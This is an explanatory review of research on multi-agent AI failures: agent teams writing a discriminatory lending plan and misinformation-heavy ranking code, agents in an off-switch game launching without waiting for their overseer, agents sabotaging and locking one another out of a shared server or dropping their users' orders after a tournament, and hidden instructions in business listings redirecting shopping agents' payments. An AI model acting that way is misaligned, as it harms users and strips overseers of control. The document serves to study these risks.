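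The researchers gave every result a business score and an ethics score. Seven models from different providers rated each proposal from 1 to 7 on business value, using a rubric from consulting competitions, and on ethics, using eight criteria adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. To score the software, the researchers ran the code on new data and measured either views and misinformation or costs and missed sepsis cases, depending on the task.

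The baseline was a single agent running the same model. In the consultancy tasks, it received the list of roles and had to simulate a discussion among them before writing, so that role-play alone could not explain a difference. Single coding agents got extra iterations because each had to do the whole job.

In both settings, teams of Opus 4.1 agents scored higher on business and lower on ethics, on average, than single agents. Across the consultancy scenarios, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics, almost half of the six-point range.

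One of the widest differences between a single agent and a team was in a lending scenario based on the case of the lender Countrywide Financial, which paid $335 million to settle claims that it charged minority borrowers more. In the scenario, a bank asked for 25 per cent more profit from consumer loans and mentioned that its most profitable customers often included lower-income households and certain minority communities. The single agent refused to target these groups and instead proposed a programme to improve customers' finances. The team proposed to look for zip codes with household incomes below $45,000, sell loans there with 18-month refinancing cycles, and keep records to defend the plan against regulators. On a scale from 0 to 1, Shen and colleagues gave the single agent 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, and the team 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

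The discrimination was visible here, unlike in the three-agent example. The bank's request named the groups and the proposal set out the income limit, so the agent that wrote the proposal had the relevant facts. It went ahead, although a single agent running the same model had refused.

### Refusals, judges and chosen scenarios

Refusals explain only about 22 per cent of the gap. They averaged 6.86 out of 7 for ethics, and single agents refused more often than teams. But when Shen and colleagues removed every refusal, along with the few proposals that abandoned the client's request, a gap of 2.27 points remained. It also remained within individual scenarios. When the client wanted to sell more painkillers, for instance, single agents that wrote a plan averaged 5.16 and teams 3.42. The gap with refusals included may be more relevant to a safety analyst, since a bank whose consultant refuses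 doesn't get a predatory lending plan.

Model judges might also reward cautious wording instead of harmless plans. Shen and colleagues paid crowdworkers to rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which system wrote them or how the models scored them. The raters had to judge what would happen if a company carried out the plan and give no credit for careful phrasing. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents 0.72 and teams 0.38, while the model judges gave them 0.85 and 0.42.

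The human ratings are stronger evidence for the direction of the gap than for its size. They agreed only moderately with the models' scores on individual proposals (a rank correlation of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement). Each proposal had one rater, and each rater saw only two or three scenarios, so it is hard to tell whether a low rating reflects a strict rater or a bad scenario. The teams also did worse on the software tasks, which avoid this problem because the researchers counted missed sepsis cases and misleading articles.

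The choice of tasks limits the result more seriously. Shen and colleagues picked situations in which profit and ethics conflict, and no program could fully achieve both goals of the software tasks. Any system that pursues the business goal harder will tend to lose ethics points on such tasks, so the higher business scores and the lower ethics scores are partly the same finding. The study can't show how often teams in ordinary use behave worse than single agents. A workshop version, *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, had reported the gap "across all settings". The later paper claims only that a single agent's good behaviour doesn't persist in a team in some realistic scenarios. This still refutes the inference from safe members to a safe team, since one counterexample is enough.

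"Ethics" here means adherence to the standards that one developer published for its own models, not ethics in general. Those standards are reasonable for testing whether a team of well-behaved agents behaves well, because the comparison needs a standard that the single agent meets. They work less well for models from other developers.

### Differences between models

Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent, produced much smaller gaps on most tasks. The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

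| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommendation | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, switching from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 improved the teams far more than the single agents. In the news task, it raised the ethics scores of teams and single agents alike by 0.213, so the gap between them stayed the same. On that task, an Opus 4.5 team recommended less misinformation than a single Opus 4.1 agent, but more than a single Opus 4.5 agent. Despite the higher averages, a few Opus 4.5 teams still wrote proposals with very low ethics scores in scenarios about a car plant and an election.

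Claude Sonnet 4 showed ethics gaps about as large as those of Opus 4.1, but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap. The GPT results are weaker evidence than they look that well-behaved agents make a well-behaved team. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even as a single agent, so a team had little good behaviour to lose. GPT-5-mini teams often failed to send correctly formatted emails and scored lower on business than single agents did. When Shen and colleagues rescored the GPT models against a rubric from OpenAI's published specification, teams and single agents differed in only some scenarios, including the lending one. All five models date from 2025. The results for Opus 4.5 suggest that better training can close the gap, but that a developer can't assume it has done so for every task.

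### How a team loses a constraint

Shen and colleagues looked for causes in the transcripts. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as web searches or financial projections, did them without considering ethics. Some agents ignored emails from agents that objected, then stopped writing to them. Members of a team can thus cut off an objector and go ahead with the plan, whereas a single agent has to deal with its own objection before it can finish.

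Other objections led only to caveats. When one agent proposed something unethical, the others often added safeguards or compliance language instead of rejecting the proposal. For example, the lending plan came to include records for regulators after agents raised concerns. Models learn in training to help whoever makes a request, and Shen and colleagues suspect that this carries over to requests from other agents.

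In one run of the news task, the team lost a constraint in stages. The brief limited misinformation to 5 per cent of the 50 recommended articles. The team's documentation repeated the aim of reducing misinformation but put the limit at 20 per cent. The agent that wrote the ranking code then gave each article a priority of 0.7 × its misinformation score + 0.3 × the confidence of that score, and ranked the highest priorities first. This favoured articles with high misinformation scores, and 88 per cent of the program's recommendations were misinformation. A single agent multiplied each article's expected engagement by (1 − 0.7 × its misinformation risk). Its recommendations also exceeded the brief's limit, with 20 per cent misinformation, and attracted 2.7 million views, compared with 4.1 million for the team's.

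The reversed formula looks more like a bug than a decision to trade truth for views. Bugs and deliberate trade-offs both lower the ethics score, so part of the measured gap may be miscoordination. Peer reviewers could have caught either, but they tended to run the existing tests and approve the change. In another run, a coder designed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked the agent in charge of the ranking engine to approve it. That agent had written a more balanced algorithm itself, but approved the request without mentioning the difference.

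Lost information is probably not the whole explanation. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy with 3 to 16 agents, different mixes of roles, and hierarchical, hub-and-spoke, flat or random structures. Changing who could write to whom made little difference to the scores. If agents mainly lacked facts that others had, better connections should have helped. The share of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered much more. We can't tell from transcripts how much each mechanism contributes. A more direct test would be to give every agent the full brief and all its constraints, then measure how much of the gap disappears.

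This work has not yet produced a tested remedy. The paper's introduction mentions experiments in which simple review did not close the gap, but it reports no results from them. The conclusion leaves monitor agents and organisation-wide constraints to future research.

### Agents that each accept an off switch

Well-behaved agents can also form a badly behaved team when they see the whole problem and calculate correctly. The clearest case concerns corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) models an agent that is unsure what its overseer wants and can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the overseer's decision. The agent counts as corrigible if waiting is at least as good for it as the alternatives.

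Suppose an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for an overseer who always decides correctly is worth 6, because the overseer blocks the action when it would do harm. If the overseer is right only with probability q, waiting is worth 6q − 4(1 − q), which exceeds 2 when q is above 0.6. The agent defers as long as it is uncertain enough and the overseer is reliable enough.

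*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) makes this condition exact and extends it to several agents. Suppose an agent believes its action's value is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let β measure how often the overseer errs. The agent is corrigible when |μ| ≤ σ²/2β. With σ = 1 and β = 1, it waits if it expects a value between −0.5 and 0.5.

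In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm, and one marketing manager can stop either campaign. The firm earns u₁ if only the first campaign runs, u₂ if only the second runs, and 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ if both run and split the budget. Both agents want to maximize the firm's profit, but each expects 0.48 from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other's. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes chooses wrongly (σ = 1, β = 1). Since 0.48 is below 0.5, each agent would wait for the manager if the other campaign were off. The table shows the profit each agent expects, with agent 1's first.

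| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 withdraws** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

The two figures in a cell differ because the agents disagree about the campaigns, although both will receive the same profit. If agent 2 launches, agent 1 expects −0.10 from launching too and −0.18 from waiting, because waiting lets the manager run only the campaign that the waiting agent thinks will lose money. Agent 2 likewise prefers launching (0.10) to waiting (0.03) when agent 1 launches. If both wait, agent 1 expects to gain by launching instead. Both launching is therefore the only equilibrium in which neither agent randomises, and the manager never gets to decide. Each agent expects a better result if both wait than if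 both launch, so their situation is much like the two subagents' prisoner's dilemma, except that these agents share a goal.

The trap depends on the manager making mistakes. A manager who never erred would always pick the best option left open, so waiting could never be worse than launching or withdrawing. The trap also depends on how the campaigns' profits combine. If they added up, campaign 2 would contribute the same amount whatever agent 1 did, so it wouldn't affect agent 1's comparison. Agrawal and colleagues prove that with additive payoffs, any number of agents that are corrigible alone are also corrigible together, whatever they believe.

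In other cases, the agent's choice depends on what its action adds once the other agent has acted. For agent 1, this is (0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂) − u₂ = 0.4(u₁ − u₂), which has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. Agent 1 launches because the mean exceeds the limit for waiting, which is half the variance, or 0.16. Sharing the budget has reduced agent 1's uncertainty more than it has reduced its expected gain.

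Pooling their evidence might help these two agents. If they came to expect zero profit from both campaigns, each would wait even if the other launched. But agents with identical beliefs can also fail. Suppose both expect a profit of 0.4 from each campaign, and running the two together adds a bonus of 0.15 to the combined profit. If one agent waits, the other does too, because 0.4 is below the limit of 0.5. If one launches, the other also launches, because its launch would add 0.55.

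Agrawal and colleagues call emergent incorrigibility "the norm" for non-additive payoffs, though their paper plots it only for weighted sums like the advertising one. Their definition also covers agents that withdraw without asking, which is less alarming than launching. The agents in the model choose simultaneously and cannot communicate, whereas LLM agents can talk to one another and defer to people largely because of their training. The theorem therefore doesn't predict how often a deployed team would bypass its overseer. It does show that testing each member with the others switched off cannot certify that the team is corrigible.

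### Which failures need a shared goal

Splitting a task among agents can hide a violation whether they share a goal or have private objectives. If the data agent belonged to a data broker, the segmentation agent to a marketing firm and the pricing agent to the bank, the bank would still overcharge the same borrowers. A shared goal makes the problem easier to fix, because teammates lose nothing by telling one another who is in group A. But a broker that sells its method for ranking zip codes has a commercial reason to keep it secret.

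The behaviour in the consultancy depends more on the agents treating one another as colleagues. Shen and colleagues deliberately excluded competing agents, so their results provide little evidence about negotiations. An agent that represented the borrowers would have a reason to press an objection that a teammate drops, and might also have a reason to exaggerate it.

The guarantee for additive payoffs holds only if the agents share goals with the overseer as well as with each other. The advertising agents have a reason to wait for the manager's decision because it tends to raise profit, which they also want. An agent that earned a commission on every campaign it launched would lack that reason even if it worked alone.

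Agrawal and colleagues leave the case of several principals open and expect it to be harder. In an earlier version of their paper, they give the example of two nations whose AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. If both systems wait for their governments, each nation gets 6. If both act at once, each gets 3. If only one acts, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2. Either system would wait if the other were switched off, but when both are running, both waiting and both acting are equilibria. If a system thinks the other will act with probability p, acting is worth 3p + 4(1 − p) and waiting is worth 2p + 6(1 − p), so it stops waiting for its government once p exceeds two-thirds.

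## How do agents with private objectives fail?

Each nation's cable system pursues the best result for its own nation, yet the two systems can leave each nation with 3 when both could have had 6. This outcome counts as a conflict because it lies off the Pareto frontier.

Hammond and colleagues warn that aligning each agent with its principal can't prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge. They give the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This serves the user well, but if every diner's assistant did the same, the restaurants would be fully booked and half empty, and diners would find it harder to get a table.

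### Social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, each participant does best by acting in a way that leaves the whole group worse off. The prisoner's dilemma is the two-agent case. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao et al., 2026) uses a version for larger groups, the public goods game. Each of n agents starts a round with one unit and either keeps it or contributes it to a common pot. The pot doubles, and all n agents share it equally, including those that contributed nothing. If c agents contribute, each agent ends the round with 2c/n units, plus 1 if it kept its own.

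In a group of four, an agent that contributes one unit gets half a unit back. An agent that serves its principal well therefore keeps the unit, whatever the others do. If all four agents keep their units, each principal gets 1, but if all four contribute, each gets 2. No principal can fix this alone, because a principal that told its own agent to contribute would lose half a unit a round. In a group of 64, the loss is almost the whole unit, because a contributor gets back only about 0.03 of it.

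Willis and colleagues asked three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write strategies for this game and two others. In the collective risk game, everyone gets a benefit if at least half the group contributes. In the common resource game, agents harvest a stock that regrows unless they take too much. The researchers told the models to be either selfish or collective, and had them turn each strategy into code. They then simulated 512 users who each picked a model and one of the two attitudes, and tended to copy users whose agents earned more. The table shows where the population settled. Welfare is 0 per cent when the group's total payoff is the lowest possible and 100 per cent when it is the highest.

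| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Small groups probably do better because a few of them consist entirely of collective agents by chance. Those groups earn so much that other users copy their agents. A group of 64 almost always contains selfish agents that earn more than the collective agents in the same group, so users copy the selfish agents instead.

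The simulated users learned only from payoffs, and their agents could not communicate with or identify one another. Willis and colleagues therefore present the results as a guide to the risks rather than a forecast. They also mention one real case, in which AI crawlers competing to download training data overloaded small code-hosting sites and knocked some offline.

Agents can also get bad results without selfish instructions. When 64 Gemini agents played the common resource game, all with collective instructions, they reached only about 50 per cent of the possible range. Their strategies failed in a large group even though they had no reason to exploit one another.

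### Resources that run out

The best-known test of LLM agents in a social dilemma is GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. Its agents share a lake of fish, a pasture or a river that their factories pollute. *Theory of Scene* (2026) sets out the rules. The resource holds up to 100 units, and in each of 12 rounds every agent privately decides how much to take. The remainder then doubles, up to 100, and the resource collapses if it falls below 5. Between rounds, the agents learn what the others took and can negotiate. Five agents could take 10 units each every round, because the remaining 50 would grow back to 100. If each took 20, nothing would be left after one round.

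Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, and Hammond and colleagues report that even the most advanced sustained the resource in only 54 per cent of cases. All those models are now old. The result is also weaker evidence about private objectives than it looks, because *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to the agents' inability to reason about the long-term effects of their harvests. A team with a single shared goal might also deplete the resource if none of its members foresaw the collapse.

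In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) separate selfishness from short-sightedness. They had four copies of a model act as households that produce and use electricity, and told each to maintain its own supply. After using its own electricity, each household lacked 2.75 kilowatt-hours a night, so the four needed 11 kilowatt-hours from a shared reserve. The reserve refilled each day by rS(1 − S/K), where S is the energy in it, K is its capacity and r is the refill rate. This amount is largest, at rK/4, when the reserve is half full.

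The researchers changed only r, which determined the largest daily refill. When that refill was 13.75 or 11 kilowatt-hours, enough to meet demand, agents running on GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve. At 10 kilowatt-hours, they let the reserve fall below half full by an average of 13 to 36 per cent, depending on the model, and at 9.17 by an average of 39 to 58 per cent. The emptier reserve then refilled more slowly, and the households had to buy more electricity from the grid.

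With a refill of 9.17, the four households could have avoided this by giving up about 1.8 kilowatt-hours a night between them, or less than half a kilowatt-hour each out of a nightly demand of 10. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even selfish households would have preserved the reserve if they had valued each round at 95 per cent of the one before. At 90 per cent, selfish households would have drained it about as badly as the worst of the real agents did. The LLM agents therefore behaved as if they were impatient, and failed their own principals as well as one another.

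They did so under hard conditions, since they could not communicate, did not know how long the experiment would last and had no record of who had taken what. But their instructions did warn that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for the whole group.

Anthropic saw a faster collapse when it asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

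Anthropic treats this as another example of conformity among copies of one model, but private objectives also play a part. An agent that asks once a minute has little chance against others that ask 30 times a second, so each has a reason to copy the others even if it can see the damage. Agents that shared the goal of completing as many jobs as possible would still need a way to take turns, but none of them would gain by skipping ahead.

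### Promises, threats and rules

People often escape social dilemmas because they expect to meet again. Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In each round, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and an agent that defects alone gets 5. After each round, they play another with probability δ. If each agent cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good, continued cooperation earns 3/(1 − δ) in expectation, while defecting now earns 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ is at least 1/2, which means the game lasts at least two rounds on average.

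Anthropic ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents could talk to each other. The agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic published no figures for this game, so it is hard to tell how often cooperation broke down or how long it lasted. Two agents that always make the same choice get 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect, so it is odd that such similar agents defected.

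An agent that promises to cooperate can still defect and take the 5. A commitment removes that temptation by making it impossible to break the promise or by penalizing the agent for breaking it. The commitment also has to be credible, meaning that the other side believes it. Hammond and colleagues expect that people will trust AI agents little by default, because anyone can deploy them remotely and delete them afterwards. But an AI system may be able to make commitments that a person can't, such as committing to erase private information it has received, since people can't forget at will.

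The same ability makes threats more effective. In the laptop sale, suppose the dealer's agent can bind itself to refuse any price below $990. The company gains $10 per machine if it accepts and nothing if it refuses, so its agent should accept, and the dealer takes $190 of the $200 joint gain on each machine. The company's agent has the same reason to bind itself first to a maximum of $810. If each agent commits before it learns of the other's commitment, the sale fails and the two firms lose a combined gain of $40,000, even though each agent made a sensible move for its principal.

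A person who can step in and cancel such a commitment makes it safer but less credible. Principals who want their threats believed may therefore prefer that no one can cancel them. Hammond and colleagues cite a Soviet Cold War system, often called Dead Hand, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. That guarantee made the system valuable as a deterrent, but it would also have made a false alarm hard to correct.

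Agents could instead bind one another with common rules. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) adds this option to GovSim's fishery. Five agents choose their catches, discuss rules, write them as short programs and vote on them. A rule that passes can fine an agent for overfishing, move fish between agents or expel an agent. The agents wrote rules that would have saved the group and then voted them down. Letting the models reason for longer helped somewhat, as did giving the group a stock of resources in advance.

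Some of the rejected rules would have expelled a member, and one version of the fishery could not feed all five agents, so a vote against a rule wasn't necessarily a mistake. Still, the agents had a way to enforce promises, which the prisoner's dilemma lacks, and they had trouble agreeing to use it.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

In the dilemmas so far, some outcome would have suited everyone. Anthropic also tested agents whose orders could not all be carried out, after seeing similar behaviour in real use. It gave three copies of the same model access to a server running an application's Python backend (the part users don't see). Each copy had to rewrite the backend in a different programming language, and none knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic watched them for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times with each of several Claude models.

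The agents consistently ended up in a "turf war". Whichever model they ran on, they soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, locked one another out of the server and disguised their own programs to protect them. Their methods became more aggressive over time.

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four groups by how they ended. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The rest were never settled. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled, while 98 per cent of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the successful episodes, the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to intervene.

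The Pareto frontier is a poor way to judge these endings. Suppose each user gets 1 if their migration succeeds and 0 otherwise. Endless fighting gives 0, 0, 0, which is a conflict because a settlement that completed any one migration would help one user without hurting the others. Victory by force gives 1, 0, 0, which is on the frontier and therefore as efficient as a truce that picks one language. These payoffs leave out the sabotage and the two users' loss of access to a server they were entitled to use.

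A truce also has drawbacks, which depend on how the agents reach it. If they stop and ask for help, each user loses a few hours, and the users then have to resolve a disagreement that only they had the authority to settle. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents instead held a tournament to see which language performed best. The losing agents gave up the codebase to the agent using Rust and abandoned their own users' instructions.

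No user had agreed to that. If a user asked for TypeScript because their team knows it, learning that Rust runs faster doesn't help them much. The tournament wasn't neutral either, because the Rust agent looked for performance measures that would seem fair to the others but would probably favour Rust. It also reasoned that it should avoid appearing to choose a metric for its own advantage. Anthropic counts agreements like this as truces, along with those in which the agents stood down.

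The three orders were incompatible, so they could not all be followed literally. The older models did the most damage by continuing to pursue theirs. On a shared server, an agent that concedes early also has no protection against one that doesn't. An agent could limit the harm to its user by stopping, explaining the conflict and letting the people who gave the orders choose the language.

### Deals that one side loses

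Agents with private objectives can also harm a principal without any conflict. If the laptops sell for $990, the sale is on the Pareto frontier, because any other price would make one firm worse off, but the company gets only a twentieth of the gain. This harm doesn't arise inside a team, because if one buying subagent gives up $10 to another, the company's total stays the same.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured such losses in a market with real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees, each with a $100 budget, about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging platform without consulting anyone.

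Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee's agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The employees did not know about this difference until the end, when they exchanged the goods sold in one of the all-Opus markets. The agents in that market had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

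In the mixed markets, employees with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku agents. When Anthropic compared prices for the same item across all four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so swapping the models of an Opus seller and a Haiku buyer would cut the price by roughly a quarter. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

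Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a difference of $5.55. Anthropic estimated a difference of only $2.45 for the same item, so much of the larger gap probably comes from what the agents happened to trade. Even the smaller estimate may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of deals at 4.05 for Opus agents and 4.06 for Haiku agents, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is fair to both sides. Anthropic also asked participants to rank the results of all four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. With so few people, that split is compatible with no preference or with a fairly strong preference for Opus. The near-identical fairness ratings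 are better evidence that the losses were hard to see.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to its chance of a sale or to the price, once Anthropic controlled for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers set. A principal with a weak agent could not compensate with simple instructions like this. However, the participants were volunteers and colleagues in a friendly market, and firms with more at stake may exploit a weaker agent more systematically.

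### Mistakes that others can exploit

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) examines a larger market in which the buyers' mistakes matter more than the sellers' bargaining skill. The researchers, mostly at Microsoft, simulated up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either restaurants or building contractors. Each customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received proposals and paid for one.

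A customer's utility was V × F − P. V is the value of a purchase that meets the request, set at twice the average price of the items, and P is the price paid. F is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. If a customer wants outdoor seating and a meal that costs $10 on average, they gain $10 by paying $10 at a restaurant that offers both, but lose $10 by paying the same at one without outdoor seating.

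When given the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash came close to the highest total utility customers could achieve. Agents did worse when they had to search for businesses themselves. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total utility fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

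All the models tended to accept the first proposal that arrived, choosing it 60 to 100 per cent of the time, and some never waited for a second. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although it was only 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market. The habit is harmless when all the offers are equally good, but otherwise it costs the customer money and takes business from a better restaurant whose agent replies a moment later.

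Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to agents' mistakes, not to misaligned incentives. The customers' agents were on their customers' side, but the other parties' incentives determine what happens to a mistake once it becomes known. If a subagent in a team always accepts the first report it receives, its teammates have a reason to correct it. In a market, the same mistake gives businesses a reason to spend money on faster replies instead of better food.

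The researchers also let businesses put false credentials, invented reviews or hidden instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these. When customers' agents ran on GPT-4o or either of two small open models, hidden instructions often redirected every payment to the dishonest business.

### Would more capable models solve this?

Better models may avoid some of these failures even if incentives stay the same. A more far-sighted agent would leave more energy in the shared reserve because its own household would benefit. A better shopping agent would compare several proposals. In these cases, an agent's mistake hurts its own principal, so a developer who improves the agent for that principal also helps prevent the wider harm.

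In the public goods game, by contrast, an agent that understands the game perfectly still keeps its unit, unless repetition, punishment or an enforceable agreement changes the payoffs. Cases like this are why Hammond and colleagues worry that greater capability may worsen conflict. A 2025 experiment by Piedrahita and colleagues, summarised in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, supports their concern. In public goods games where agents could pay to punish free-riders, models built for reasoning free-rode more and opted out of punishing others. Their own payoffs fell along with the group's, so they were not simply profiting at the others' expense.

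In the turf war, agents on Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours, whereas those on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 left dozens of episodes unresolved after four. But agents on the Mythos models often locked the others out first, and only later restored their access and agreed to a truce, so Anthropic doesn't conclude that stronger models are simply better at making peace. The 98 per cent figure for Mythos 5 describes how the episodes ended, so it includes some in which one agent had already won by force.

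If those agents had not changed course, their greater skill would have made the lockout quicker and harder to reverse. The newer models were also trained differently from the older ones, so the results can't separate the effect of capability from that of a greater willingness to consider what other agents want. Anthropic treats the two as independent and argues that developers need to work on that willingness directly.

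An agent's bargaining results depend on how capable it is compared with the agent it faces. If every employee in Project Deal switched from Haiku to Opus, buyers and sellers would gain about equally in skill, and prices might hardly change. If only the sellers switched, buyers would pay more for the same goods. A new model can therefore make each agent that uses it a better representative while leaving people without it worse off.

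## Can one agent believe what another tells it?

An agent that bargains hard for its principal may also have a reason to mislead the agent it bargains with. Suppose the company's negotiating subagent hears that the staff need the most powerful laptop on the list. If the claim comes from the subagent that compares models, that subagent may have misread the requirements, but it gains nothing from the mistake, because a bad purchase lowers its payoff as much as anyone's. The dealer's sales agent may know more about the machines, but the dealer may earn more on the expensive one. An analyst needs to ask how often either agent gets such things wrong and, only for the sales agent, what the dealer wants the company to believe.

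Game theorists call both messages cheap talk, because they bind nobody and don't change the payoffs by themselves. *Lecture 4* of a game theory course at MIT (Wolitzky, 2024) describes the two extremes. If the sender and the receiver rank the outcomes identically, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything it knows and the receiver believes it. If one can gain only what the other loses, no equilibrium gives either of them more than they would get without talking.

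Every cheap-talk game also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Neither side can improve on this alone, since a careful message has no effect on a receiver who ignores it. So even though a shared goal removes the reason to lie, it doesn't guarantee that teammates will listen to one another.

Talk can also work between agents with private objectives. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) shows this with a village hunt. Each villager has a private cost of hunting, somewhere between 0 and slightly more than 1, and gets a benefit of 1 if everyone hunts but no benefit if anyone stays home. Without talk, nobody hunts. Somebody's cost might exceed 1, so villagers with costs just below 1 won't take the risk, which makes hunting riskier for those with slightly lower costs, and so on down. If the villagers first announce "yes" or "no", those with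 costs below 1 can say yes, and everyone hunts if all say yes. Nobody gains by lying, because a false yes doesn't help a villager whose cost is above 1, and a false no from a villager whose cost is below 1 can only prevent a hunt that would have benefited them.

### How much a biased adviser can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the cases between the extremes. A sender knows something that the receiver doesn't, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In the standard example, the sender knows a state θ that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the dealer and the company, θ is the computing power that the staff need, and a is the power of the machine that the company buys. The company's loss is (a − θ)² and the dealer's is (a − θ − b)², where the bias b is how much more power the dealer wants to sell than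 the staff need.

With b = 0, the dealer's agent can report θ exactly and the company can believe it. With b = 0.1, the agent would no longer report θ exactly. If the company took its reports at face value, the agent would report 0.6 when the staff needed 0.5. If the company subtracted 0.1 from every report to correct for this, the agent would add 0.2 instead.

A vaguer message can still be honest. Suppose the agent says only whether θ is below or above a cutoff c. The company then buys the machine at the midpoint of the reported range, which is c/2 for "below" and (1 + c)/2 for "above". When θ = c, the dealer must be indifferent between these two machines, so its favourite, c + b, must lie halfway between them. Solving c + b = (1 + 2c)/4 gives c = 1/2 − 2b.

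At b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and the company buys a machine of power 0.15 or 0.65. When θ is exactly 0.3, the dealer would like to sell a machine of power 0.4, which is equally far from both. The dealer prefers the weaker machine when θ is below the cutoff and the stronger one when θ is above it, so it has no reason to lie about which side θ is on.

To convey more, the agent must divide the scale into more ranges, each 4b longer than the one below it. Three ranges fit between 0 and 1 only if b is less than 1/12, or about 0.083. Once b reaches 0.25, the cutoff between two ranges falls to 0 and the agent can convey nothing. The table shows the most the agent can convey at several levels of bias.

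| Bias b | What the message can convey | Company's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The exact state | 0 |
| 0.05 | Whether the state is below 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | Whether the state is below or above 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | Nothing | 0.083 |

The dealer loses from this too. Its expected loss is the company's plus b², so at b = 0.1 it loses 0.041. It would lose only 0.01 if the company could believe exact reports, so a dealer that could commit its agent to honest reports would want to.

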